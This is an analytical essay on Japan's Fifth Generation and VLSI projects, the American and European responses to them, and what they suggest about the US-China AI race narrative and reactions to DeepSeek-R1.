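MITI set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo, and research began there in April 1982. Eight companies took part: Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, Toshiba, Mitsubishi, Oki, Matsushita and Sharp. Ray (1993), in *Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology*, reports that MITI had planned for the companies to match the government's money. Matching funds would have doubled the budget, but the companies only lent researchers, and the government paid for those too. It spent about 54 billion yen over ten years, or $417 million according to Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*.

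ICOT bet on two ideas. The first was logic programming, in which the programmer supplies facts and rules instead of a list of steps, and the computer answers a question by looking for a proof. For example, given the facts that Anna is Ben's parent and Ben is Carl's parent, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can work out that Anna is Carl's grandparent. With thousands of rules there are a huge number of possible proofs, and an ordinary computer of the time tried them one after another. The second idea was a parallel machine with 1,000 processors that could try many proofs at once.

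When ICOT presented its results in June 1992, its three largest machines had only 256 processors each. The government extended the project by a year to keep working toward 1,000 processors, and then by another year so that researchers could rewrite the programs for conventional computers. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) praised ICOT's technical work for showing that logic could guide the design of machines and software together, and that parallel processing brought enormous gains.

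But by then, cheaper computers had overtaken ICOT's. Companies such as Intel and Sun Microsystems sold general-purpose machines or chips in large numbers, so they could afford to improve them quickly. A program written for an ordinary workstation ran faster on the next model, whereas a specialised machine needed a new design to keep up. Ordinary computers could also run the software customers already had.

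AI research had changed direction too. Ray cites a 1992 Nature article arguing that, by the mid-1980s, neural networks (the approach behind today's leading AI models) and other kinds of parallel computer looked more promising than ICOT's. But MITI had told the Ministry of Finance that it would build a 1,000-processor machine, so it continued with the plan. *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, an assessment in ICOT's archive, similarly argues that nobody can fix the phases and milestones of ten years of basic research in advance. State direction seems to have made ICOT less flexible without making it faster than its competitors. The companies had little reason to defend the result, and NEC left its logo off the equipment it showed in 1992.

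Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reply that the Fifth Generation project was never meant to make Japanese industry more competitive, only to pay for basic research that would benefit the whole world. The government did offer the software to anyone who wanted it, including foreigners, according to a New York Times story that Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. But MITI expected companies to pay half, which is hard to explain if they weren't supposed to gain from it. A better defence is that the project trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers in advanced computer science, according to the same story. Odagiri and colleagues (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, consider the spread of knowledge its most important benefit, though they doubt that the project is a good model for later ones.

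### How the project alarmed other countries

Japanese chipmakers had caught up with American ones by about 1980, so it was easy to believe that Japan could do the same in AI. In their book *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan was about to take over a technology Americans had invented. Feigenbaum took this message to Congress, where he called reasoning machines "the manifest destiny of computing" (Roland and Shiman, *Strategic Computing*, 2002). Many computer scientists thought he was exaggerating. He also had an interest in the outcome, because he suggested that the response should involve the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had long funded his research.

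Congress took the warning seriously. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a leading staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, that the agency seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. Cooper wanted $50 million to start an AI programme, and Battista recommended spending substantially more. Cooper and other DARPA officials had visited Japan to look at the project and thought the Japanese were far behind the United States and on the wrong path, but they used the threat anyway. Cooper later admitted, "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies." He had little reason to invent such an unflattering story, so his account is good evidence that officials can promote a race narrative they don't believe.

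Cooper was promoting the Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the official plan, estimated that the programme would cost about $600 million in its first five years. DARPA wanted to build self-driving vehicles, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. The plan's executive summary argues from military needs and recent technical advances and doesn't mention Japan. Two members of a Pentagon advisory panel, Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, doubted that AI was as ready as DARPA claimed. The panel didn't report until December 1984, a year after the funding had become law.

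American companies formed their own research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). Britain started the Alvey Programme and the European Community started ESPRIT, both of which paid for joint research between companies and universities.

| Response | Start | Money | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing | 1983 | $1 billion by 1993 | US Defense Department |
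| MCC | 1982–83 | Research budget of almost $70 million by 1985 | Member companies |
| Alvey | 1983 | £350 million over five years | British government (£200 million) and companies |
| ESPRIT | 1984 | $5.6 billion, by one estimate | European Community and participants |

The Japanese government's plan put commercial pressure on the American companies in MCC. They feared losing their markets to Japanese competitors, and no American official had to order them to act. They responded partly by cooperating on research. Antitrust law had discouraged such cooperation between competitors, so in 1984 Congress cut the liability that joint research ventures faced to a third of the normal level. MCC had 21 members by the following year.

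The British government first hoped to work with Japan, but learned in 1981 that the Japanese mainly wanted access to British AI expertise. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, reportedly compared this to "cooperating with a vacuum cleaner". The Alvey programme then funded about 200 projects. Ray, who helped evaluate it, credits it with building lasting links between companies and universities. But British computer companies lost market share while it ran, and some of the largest came under full or partial foreign ownership.

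Strategic Computing never produced the machine intelligence DARPA had promised either, although it advanced parallel computing. One of the more adaptable responses to Japan's program was a laboratory in Munich that the computer makers ICL, Bull and Siemens opened in 1984 without government money. It was about half ICOT's size and worked on more modest projects closer to its owners' businesses. Ray notes that it could change direction when circumstances changed.

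Japan never gained the lead in AI that other countries had feared. ICOT's own choices explain most of its failure, and the foreign programmes contributed little to it. Japan's announcement only partly explains those programmes, because DARPA wanted a large AI programme for its own reasons and Britain was already looking for ways to help its computer industry. The announcement probably made the programmes larger and easier to approve. It also affected how governments spent the money, which Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, considers the main effect abroad, since there had previously been little contact between European companies and universities.

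### A state-led project that worked

MITI had done much better with computer chips. From 1976 to 1980 it supported a project to develop very large-scale integrated (VLSI) circuits, which pack many more components onto each chip. Sakakibara (1983), in *From Imitation to Innovation*, traces the shared laboratory at the project's centre to the governing Liberal Democratic Party, whose leaders had heard that IBM was planning a new line of computers with such chips. Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba took part. They were fierce competitors who had at first opposed sharing a laboratory, and they took about six months to agree on where to put it. The project cost about 70 billion yen ($288 million). The government lent 30 billion yen without interest, and the companies paid the rest.

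The laboratory's manager, Yasuo Tarui, said that by 1980 Japan had caught up with IBM in chip technology and seemed to have passed it in drawing circuits with electron beams. Foreign suppliers' share of the Japanese market for chipmaking equipment fell from 70–80% to about 50%. The Computer History Museum credits the project's commercial follow-up with putting Japan ahead in 64K memory chips. METI, MITI's successor, reported in a 2018 white paper that Japan's share of the world chip market rose from 28% in 1975 to 52% in 1988.

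The project probably deserves only part of the credit for that rise. Ray quotes the scholar Daniel Okimoto's view that the companies would probably have made the same advances later without it. It's also unclear how much the companies gained from working together. Sakakibara thinks the shared laboratory was the most important reason for the project's success, but most of the research took place in the companies' own laboratories. Only 16% of the patent applications were for joint inventions by people from different companies.

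American chipmakers called the project unfair competition. In January 1980 MITI promised to license its patents to them, but the project still became a major controversy in trade disputes between the two countries, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*. The Computer History Museum says Japanese progress in chips and disk drives prompted Americans to form research consortia. So rivals responded both to a state project that worked and to one that didn't. Foreign governments and companies have to react to a plan years before they can see its results.

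### Why one project succeeded and the other failed

The amount of state money doesn't explain the projects' different results very well. The government put about 7.5 billion yen a year into the VLSI project and 5.4 billion into the Fifth Generation. But the chipmakers also spent 40 billion yen of their own, so they had a reason to make sure the research was useful. They expected IBM's new computers by 1980, so they knew roughly what they had to match and by when. They could also put better chips into products they already sold. ICOT, by contrast, was trying to invent a kind of computer that nobody had built, with little company money at stake and no customers waiting for it.

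These advantages don't guarantee success, as two less famous MITI projects show. In 1962 the ministry and three companies began sharing the cost of a computer to compete with IBM's 1401. The companies had a known target, their own money at risk and a product in mind. But they had trouble fitting their parts together, and IBM then released its System/360, which made the result obsolete. In 1985 MITI started SIGMA, a 25 billion yen project to automate the writing of software. Companies contributed to SIGMA too, but its tools were no better than those already on sale. MITI also expected some participating companies to sell SIGMA's tools even though those companies supported rival operating systems.

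A known target therefore helps only if it doesn't change too quickly, and company money only if the project suits the companies' own plans. These few cases, all from one country and one ministry, can't show how much each factor matters.

### How far the comparison with China goes

Japan was a democracy during all of these projects, so state direction of technology isn't unique to party-states. In the VLSI project, the push for companies to work together came from elected politicians. But the Japanese government couldn't always make companies do what it wanted. In the early 1970s MITI offered six computer makers large subsidies to merge into two or three groups, but they never merged.

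The Fifth Generation's failure is a poor guide to how China's AI companies will do. The project had one institute, ICOT, and one basic design, so a wrong choice affected everything it built. China has several private labs with competing models, and if DeepSeek chooses badly, Alibaba or Moonshot may not. Like the companies in Japan's VLSI project, these labs also sell products to customers and have American products to catch up with.

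Competing labs can still all make the same mistake, though. Chinese labs, like American ones, are all building large language models, and a better approach could surprise them all. Beijing also has more influence over the chips they depend on than over their models. If it steered the labs toward a poor domestic chip, they would all suffer.

METI's white paper suggests that China's chip industry also depends more on state support than Japan's did. It estimates that subsidies were at most 0.3–0.5% of sales for the VLSI companies between 1973 and 1984, compared with 1.3–4.1% for Chinese chip companies between 2009 and 2017. The Japanese figure is rough because companies didn't have to report subsidies separately, and METI has an interest in making Japan's past policy look modest. The VLSI comparison would also become less useful if Chinese labs took the lead in AI, because they could no longer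 learn what was possible from American models.

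## Do American labs race because of China, or say they do?

In 1983 Robert Cooper of DARPA played up the Japanese threat to win funding for a programme he wanted anyway. Critics accuse American AI companies of using China in the same way. The companies promote a race narrative, the public claim that the United States and China are competing for AI and that one of them will win. The Internet Governance Project (2026) points out that this presents private firms' competition for profits as a contest between rival national systems. A safety law that slows every American lab equally then seems to help an adversary.

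### From a sales pitch to national policy

American fears of losing an AI race to China date from the State Council's 2017 plan to lead the world by 2030, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Starting that year, Sam Altman repeatedly warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. When they asked for his source, he replied, "I've heard things." One official who looked into the claim concluded, "It was just being used as a sales pitch." Landymore relays this account from a New Yorker investigation in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*. The official is anonymous, and Altman may have believed a rumour, but no evidence of such a project has since emerged.

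According to the same investigation, Greg Brockman considered playing powers such as China and Russia against each other in 2017, perhaps by starting a bidding war for OpenAI's technology. OpenAI staff called this the "countries plan". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, described it as a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation would have to give OpenAI money. The company dropped the plan months later, after some employees threatened to quit. If OpenAI's leaders had mainly feared a Chinese AGI, they would probably not have considered inviting China to bid.

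Mark Zuckerberg used competition with China to defend his company when he testified to the Senate in April 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that if the United States restricted work on technologies such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". He had also prepared to use the argument if asked about monopoly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites his prepared notes, in which he called American technology companies a "key asset for America" and warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Two years before the hearing, he had been courting the Chinese government, and had jogged through Tiananmen Square.

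In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI gave official backing to the narrative of a race with China. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and many members came from the technology industry. The commission warned that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended more money for research, a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The spending would have helped the industry, but the controls would have reduced American equipment makers' sales, so self-interest doesn't explain all the recommendations.

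Senators heard similar arguments at hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a thematic analysis of those hearings, finds that industry representatives first linked unrestricted AI development to American values, and that several senators then adopted the idea. Some participants also described strict regulation as the Chinese approach. That argument doesn't depend on how close China is to catching up, so evidence of an American lead can't refute it.

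In 2024, opponents of California's SB 1047 cited competition with China as a reason to reject the bill, which would have required companies to safety-test their most powerful models before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The next year, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised more than $100 million and opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

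OpenAI (2025) relied heavily on the argument about competition with China in its March 2025 submission to the White House, which had asked for advice on a national AI plan. Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China in the submission, with at least one in every proposal.

| Subject | What OpenAI wanted | How it brought in China |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Exemption from state rules such as SB 1047 for companies that cooperate voluntarily with the federal government | States can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones |
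| Copyright | Freedom to train models on copyrighted material | Chinese developers probably have the same data and won't respect copyright |
| Exports | Easier sales to more friendly countries, and a coordinated ban on Huawei's chips | Other countries should build on American AI instead of Chinese AI |
| Infrastructure | Policies to speed up the building of data centres and power supplies | China can commandeer the resources it needs |
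| Government use | Faster adoption of AI by federal agencies | China has ambitious targets for its own agencies |

OpenAI would probably have wanted most of this even if China had no AI industry, because it was fighting copyright lawsuits and needed electricity. But some of its claims about China were sound. In a second submission that October, OpenAI (2025) noted that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, compared with 51 in the United States. That is a good reason to worry about American electricity supplies, though not to exempt OpenAI from safety laws. OpenAI's description of DeepSeek as "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled" was weaker, because DeepSeek's money then came from Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund.

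The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, opened by describing a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The first policy it listed was to remove "red tape and onerous regulation", much as OpenAI had asked. But the administration also promised to invest in biosecurity, AI evaluation and research on controlling AI systems, so officials can evidently believe in a race and still support some safety work. Warnings about losing to China also don't always succeed. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation made that argument in 2025, but Congress did not enact the ban.

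### What can documents show about motive?

*When the Chips are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, traces the narrative of a race with China through the technology industry's public statements and compares them with the policies the speakers wanted. The Transformer article, written by one of the four, draws on newspaper advertisements, white papers, congressional testimony and interviews with China specialists. Both find that companies have used China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Both also argue that the narrative misrepresents China's aims, though the article accepts that some people who repeat it sincerely believe it.

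Hashim edits Transformer, so the article isn't independent confirmation of the paper. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving also funded CSET and RAND, two research organisations that helped shape the Biden administration's policy on China, and gave OpenAI $30 million. The foundation's former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. The article is fairly critical of the foundation's other grantees, even though these ties might have given Transformer a reason to be gentler with them.

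Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, studied company submissions, speeches and congressional hearings. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Instead of disputing that there is a race, Abiri tests three assumptions behind this belief:

- *A faster country gains a lasting lead.* Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months.
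- *Regulation slows innovation.* Abiri finds that well-designed rules often help companies, partly by reducing uncertainty. However, as Abiri acknowledges, much of the research concerns environmental rules, which may be a poor guide to AI.
- *Winning without safeguards makes a country safer.* Abiri argues that it makes cyberattacks, biological weapons and uncontrollable AI more likely for everyone.

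Supporters of racing could cite the shrinking gap as a reason to hurry. Abiri's better point is that a few months gained by dropping safeguards won't protect a country for long if its rival soon catches up. This argument is persuasive unless the last few months of the race are decisive, as many supporters of racing believe.

These studies are good evidence that several companies with different interests use the China argument, and that they attach it to policies that would benefit them. They are much weaker evidence of why the companies use it. According to the White House (2025), the public sent more than 10,000 comments on the planned AI policy, and Abiri quotes only four companies' submissions. Trump had also already ordered a plan to enhance American "global dominance", and OpenAI quoted that order at the top of its submission. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer,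 "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Companies therefore had good reason to mention China whether or not they were worried about it.

### Is China a pretext?

Some critics think American companies are racing each other and using China as an excuse. *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (The Wire China, 2025) contrasts Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence with China's long-term development goals. Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's judgement that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They compare the industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups that had privileged information and stood to gain from competition exaggerated foreign threats for that reason.

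This view combines two claims. The first is that competition with American rivals determines how fast the labs move, and OpenAI's founding emails and both "code reds" support it. The second is that the companies don't mean what they say about China. That claim needs separate evidence, because an executive could sincerely worry about Beijing and still bring forward a launch in response to Google.

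The best evidence of insincerity concerns OpenAI in 2017. Altman made a claim about a Chinese project to people he wanted money from, and he couldn't support it. The countries plan also suggests that OpenAI's leaders saw rivalry between states as a way to raise funds. Both accounts are second-hand and describe a few people at one lab nine years ago, so they do little to show that Google or Anthropic is insincere today.

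The narrative has survived changes in government, which also supports the critics. Many Biden officials wanted to stop China from reaching AGI first, so they restricted its supply of chips. Several of Trump's advisers don't expect AGI soon, and one of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea that it is imminent "a distraction". Yet the Trump administration still says it is in a race, which it now defines as getting the world to use American technology. Talk of a race can justify both blocking and encouraging chip sales, so it is weak evidence of what the speaker fears.

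### The case that the fear is sincere

Dario Amodei and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner each expressed fear of China in a widely read essay in 2024. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente" of democracies that would develop AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing power and electricity.

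*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the reasoning behind such proposals the "dominance doctrine". According to this doctrine, once AI systems can do most AI research themselves, a country with slightly better systems will improve them faster and keep extending its lead. It could then develop weapons that neutralise its rivals' defences, perhaps including their nuclear forces. Aschenbrenner thought "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Someone who believes this will care a great deal about a Chinese lab that is nine months behind.

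The doctrine assumes the winner can control its AI, and finishing first may not help if it can't. Amadori and colleagues contrast this doctrine with an "extinction doctrine", whose supporters expect similar progress but think humanity will lose control. Amodei takes both dangers seriously. In 2023 he warned Congress of "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security from AI within two to three years, and argued that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries.

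Aschenbrenner was worried about what China might do later, and wrote about what would happen "if and when the CCP mobilizes". Critics often reply that Beijing isn't sprinting toward AGI, which only partly answers him. Evidence about China's current plans can show that the danger is less urgent, but it can't rule out a later mobilization.

Aschenbrenner also launched a hedge fund soon after publishing the essay. It reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, which would benefit from the build-out he recommended. This gives him a financial interest in being believed. But someone who sincerely expected AGI by 2027 would probably make the same investments, so the fund is poor evidence that the essay was insincere.

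Biden officials' actions are stronger evidence of sincerity. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released, the administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The restrictions hurt American companies, and the officials were not selling chips or AI models themselves. Axios reporters later wrote that "every background conversation" with Biden's senior team "came back to China".

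But an official can sincerely hold a belief that came from someone with an interest in spreading it. Transformer traces the administration's thinking partly to Schmidt, RAND and CSET. Several people behind the chip controls had worked at CSET, and one, Jason Matheny, had also worked for Schmidt's commission. Matheny had earlier studied risks to human survival at Oxford, so describing this group simply as industry lobbyists would be misleading. The more likely problem is that they shared assumptions about AGI that few people in government could check.

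### Nvidia, Anthropic and the sale of chips

American companies disagree about how to respond to China, and their views mostly follow their interests. They might agree if China were simply a danger that everyone could see. Nvidia, which would earn more by selling chips to China, called export controls "misguided" and said that America wins by sharing its technology. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI developers and doesn't sell chips, wants strict controls. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft belong to a trade group that has opposed tightening export controls.

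Companies also seem to adjust their arguments to what officials will accept. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that when the White House asked for comments in March 2025, no major technology company suggested giving China leading American AI hardware. A few months later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, persuaded Trump to allow sales of the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export rules. Huang argued that the United States was better off if China depended on American chips. In December Trump also approved the more powerful H200, in return for a 25% fee on sales (Babic and Wong, 2026).

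Huang may well believe his argument. After Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, Chinese officials took the possibility of dependence seriously enough to discourage purchases of the H20. But their reaction also showed a weakness in Huang's plan, since a country that knows its supplier wants it dependent has a reason to buy elsewhere.

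There is better evidence that Anthropic means what it says about China. Amodei says the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to stop firms with links to the Chinese Communist Party from using Claude. It may also have had a commercial motive, to stop competitors from copying its models. Still, a company that used China only as a talking point would probably not have given up that much money.

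Even if Anthropic is sincere, that wouldn't show that China determines how fast it works. Amodei suggested at Davos that he and Demis Hassabis could work things out if the United States cut off China's chips. The government was doing the opposite, so nobody has been able to test this. They would also have needed Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg to cooperate, and all three have their own reasons to hurry.

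The case for chip controls also conflicts with the case for weaker safety rules. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who wants strong controls, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. If that lead is real and the controls preserve it, American labs can take more time for safety testing. A company that cites China both to support the controls and to avoid taking that time needs to explain why the lead still isn't big enough.

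The idea that China is a pretext for racing fits OpenAI's 2017 pitch well but fits the Biden officials poorly. Anthropic seems to have both a sincere fear of China and a commercial interest in acting on it. For most other companies, there is too little public evidence to distinguish sincere fear from commercial interest.

### Could the story make itself true?

A race between states could become real even if companies first exaggerated it to win money or avoid regulation. If American officials believe the story, restrict China's access to chips and announce that they want global dominance, Chinese officials may conclude that the United States intends to keep China permanently behind and speed up their own programmes. Americans can then cite that response as proof that they were right. Rendall and colleagues warn that China "may feel compelled" to race if the narrative takes hold.

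The American half of this process is well advanced. By March 2026, executives and lawmakers were meeting at the Hill and Valley Forum in Washington, where the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, gave the keynote address. *Washington and Silicon Valley have found their common enemy* (Munis, 2026) identifies that enemy as China.

The evidence from China is mixed. Chip policy fits the theory best, because American export controls strengthened Beijing's commitment to a domestic industry. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations accused "a certain developed country" of seeking "technological hegemony" in AI. But Xi had told officials to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies in 2018, four years before the main chip controls. China's 2017 AI plan also came before most of the American lobbying and helped inspire it. American companies therefore didn't create China's ambitions in AI, although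 they may have exaggerated how focused those ambitions were on reaching AGI quickly.

Chinese regulation offers less support for the theory. Abiri notes that in July 2023 Beijing dropped a proposal to license every generative AI service before release. Chinese officials may have worried about falling behind the United States, but they also wanted economic growth, and they kept their rules on political content and security assessments. Abiri acknowledges that Beijing's internal debates are secret, so scholars have to infer motives from published statements and successive drafts.

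The race narrative can also weaken the people arguing for caution. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its plan. One Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is a single anecdote, but American race talk could plausibly increase risk in China this way even if Beijing never starts a crash programme for AGI.

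So far, the argument that the race is self-fulfilling is fairly convincing for chips but not for AGI. China's central government still hasn't gathered its best chips in one or two labs. Graylin argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the competition with China is real, but that the belief that the first country to reach AGI wins permanently needs closer examination. The two governments may still be able to step back from the race. In 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that they were considering official talks on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. Around the same time, Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard.

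## What did DeepSeek-R1 reveal about whom American labs and officials respond to?

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem step by step before answering, on 20 January 2025. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science tests. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output, compared with OpenAI's $60, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). R1 was also an open-weight model, free for anyone to download. It was therefore both a cheap commercial rival and a Chinese technical advance, and the reactions to it give some evidence of which worried Americans more.

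### What to look for

A lab responding to a commercial rival would cut prices, bring releases forward or copy popular features, and it would do the same if the rival were Canadian. A response to China as a competing state would involve export controls, bans or public spending on AI, which a Canadian release would be unlikely to provoke. Extra spending on data centres could be either kind of response.

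This test is biased because companies and governments tend to react with the tools they have, whatever their motives. Companies set prices, and governments write export rules. A company can also change a price in a day, whereas a law takes months or years, so judging by the first few weeks will make the reaction look more commercial than it was.

### The first months after R1

| Date (2025) | Event | Did R1 cause it? |
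|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Trump revokes Biden's executive order on AI | No |
| 21 January | OpenAI, SoftBank and others announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres | No |
| 24 January | Meta says it will spend up to $65 billion in 2025 | Probably not |
| 27 January | Nvidia's shares fall 17%, and Altman promises to "pull up some releases" | Yes, mostly |
| Late January | The US Navy tells its staff not to use DeepSeek | Yes |
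| 31 January | OpenAI releases its o3-mini model | Not the date, but perhaps the terms |
| 4 February | Australia bans DeepSeek from federal government systems | Yes |
| 6 February | OpenAI shows users more of o3-mini's reasoning | Yes |
| Early February | Two members of Congress propose banning DeepSeek from government devices | Yes |
| April | The US requires a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chips to China | Partly |
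| 5 August | OpenAI releases two open-weight models | Partly |

Biden's order had required developers to share safety test results for their most powerful models with the government. Trump had already promised during his campaign to revoke it, though one might also expect that from a government in a hurry to beat China. Stargate and Meta's budget were also too large for anyone to have planned in a few days. Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta's figure after R1 came out but before the market fell, so he wasn't reassuring frightened investors.

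OpenAI had finished o3-mini before R1 came out, so the model was not a response to R1. In December, OpenAI said o3-mini could arrive by the end of January. On 17 January, Altman wrote that it was finished and would be out in about two weeks, and he thanked the outside safety researchers who had tested it, as BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?* recounts. It came out exactly two weeks later. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025), written within two weeks of R1's release, mistakenly describes o3-mini as a response to R1.

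R1 may still have changed what OpenAI offered. On 23 January, Altman said that people using the free version of ChatGPT would get o3-mini too. DeepSeek's chatbot was free, so the offer could have been an attempt to keep users. OpenAI also priced o3-mini 63% below the model it replaced, but o3-mini was about twice the price of R1. Prices had been falling across the industry before R1, so the discount alone is weak evidence that R1 influenced OpenAI.

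### How the labs reacted

The best evidence comes from Altman's own statements. On 27 January he called R1 "impressive" and said it was "invigorating to have a new competitor", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman vows ‘better models’*. He didn't mention China. Four days later, in a question-and-answer session on Reddit, he said OpenAI would soon show users more of its models' reasoning, which R1 displayed and OpenAI had mostly hidden. He gave "credit to R1 for updating us", a rare case of a lab's head attributing a particular product change to a particular rival. The change followed within a week.

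In the same session, Altman said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models. Fortune (2025) reports that several leading AI companies changed their position on these models after R1's launch and the market's reaction to it. In July, Altman postponed OpenAI's own open-weight models, one of its main responses to R1, saying that the company needed more time for safety tests. They were released in August, more than six months after R1.

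Meta executives reportedly panicked because they feared that Llama 4, then in development, would be worse than DeepSeek's model. Sherwood News' *One year after the DeepSeek freak, the AI industry has adjusted* describes an internal race to give Llama similar reasoning abilities, followed by a "bungled, incomplete launch" months later. One Meta employee told the Financial Times that the main frustration was "Why didn't we come up with this first?" In public, the company said it wanted the United States, not China, to set the global AI standard. The employee was worried about being beaten while the company talked about China, as one would expect if the real pressure was commercial. But this is one anonymous employee, and Meta's managers may have worried about both losing to a competitor and China setting the standard.

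These reactions suggest that R1 pushed American labs to move faster, but there is much less evidence that it made them less careful. Mercer and colleagues mention speculation that OpenAI would rush its next release, but thought it was too early to tell. Llama 4's poor launch suggests that hurrying may have damaged the product, but it doesn't show that Meta skipped safety tests.

Anthropic's first public response was different. Dario Amodei argued in a late January essay that R1 was roughly what one should expect from the steady fall in the cost of AI, and that it made chip export controls more important. This call for state action was in line with the wider record of lobbying over China.

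### How Washington reacted

Trump called R1 "a wake-up call for our industries" on the day Nvidia's shares fell, but he also welcomed the idea of cheaper AI. The quickest official actions were bans on using DeepSeek's products. These bans mostly protected government data and did nothing to slow Chinese developers or speed up American ones. Italy's privacy regulator blocked DeepSeek's app nationwide, but it had also temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, so its action is weak evidence of rivalry with China.

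Members of Congress made several proposals. In late January, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to cut off American cooperation with China on AI. In June, a bipartisan group proposed the No Adversarial AI Act, which would generally bar federal agencies from using AI from countries such as China. Taboga notes that Congress had not passed the act as of August 2026.

The licence requirement for H20 chips was the strongest early measure. R1 probably helped the requirement's supporters, since DeepSeek had trained the model on a similar, weakened Nvidia chip. But Reuters reported in January 2025 that officials had been discussing limits on the H20 since Biden was president. His administration had also issued broad chip export rules a week before R1 appeared. The Trump administration withdrew those rules in May and allowed H20 sales again that summer, which is hard to explain if fear of DeepSeek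 was driving its policy.

Officials considered much tougher measures in private. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) lists four from 2025:

- The Commerce Department thought about putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, a trade blacklist that would effectively cut off American access to their models without a licence.
- Two security offices considered publishing a warning about Chinese labs.
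- The White House considered making American companies liable for security breaches if they hosted Chinese models.
- Commerce drafted rules that would have used its powers over supply chains against Chinese open models.

Officials who didn't want regulation to hold back innovation stopped all four ideas. The account comes from anonymous sources, and it leaves unclear how much R1 in particular influenced any of them.

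The US government did little in response to R1, although commentators called it a "Sputnik moment". Within a year of the Soviet satellite's launch in October 1957, Congress had created NASA and passed a large programme of federal spending on education. It did nothing comparable after R1. Companies supplied the overwhelming majority of the money that went into American AI in 2025, much of it from budgets they had announced before R1's release.

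### What investors thought had happened

Moonshot AI, another Chinese lab, provided a second test when it released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Taboga, who works at Italy's central bank, compared how share prices moved around the two releases, measuring each change from the closing price on the first date to the closing price on the last.

| | R1: 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3: 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
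| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| OpenAI (futures) | No data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | No data | −1.8% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
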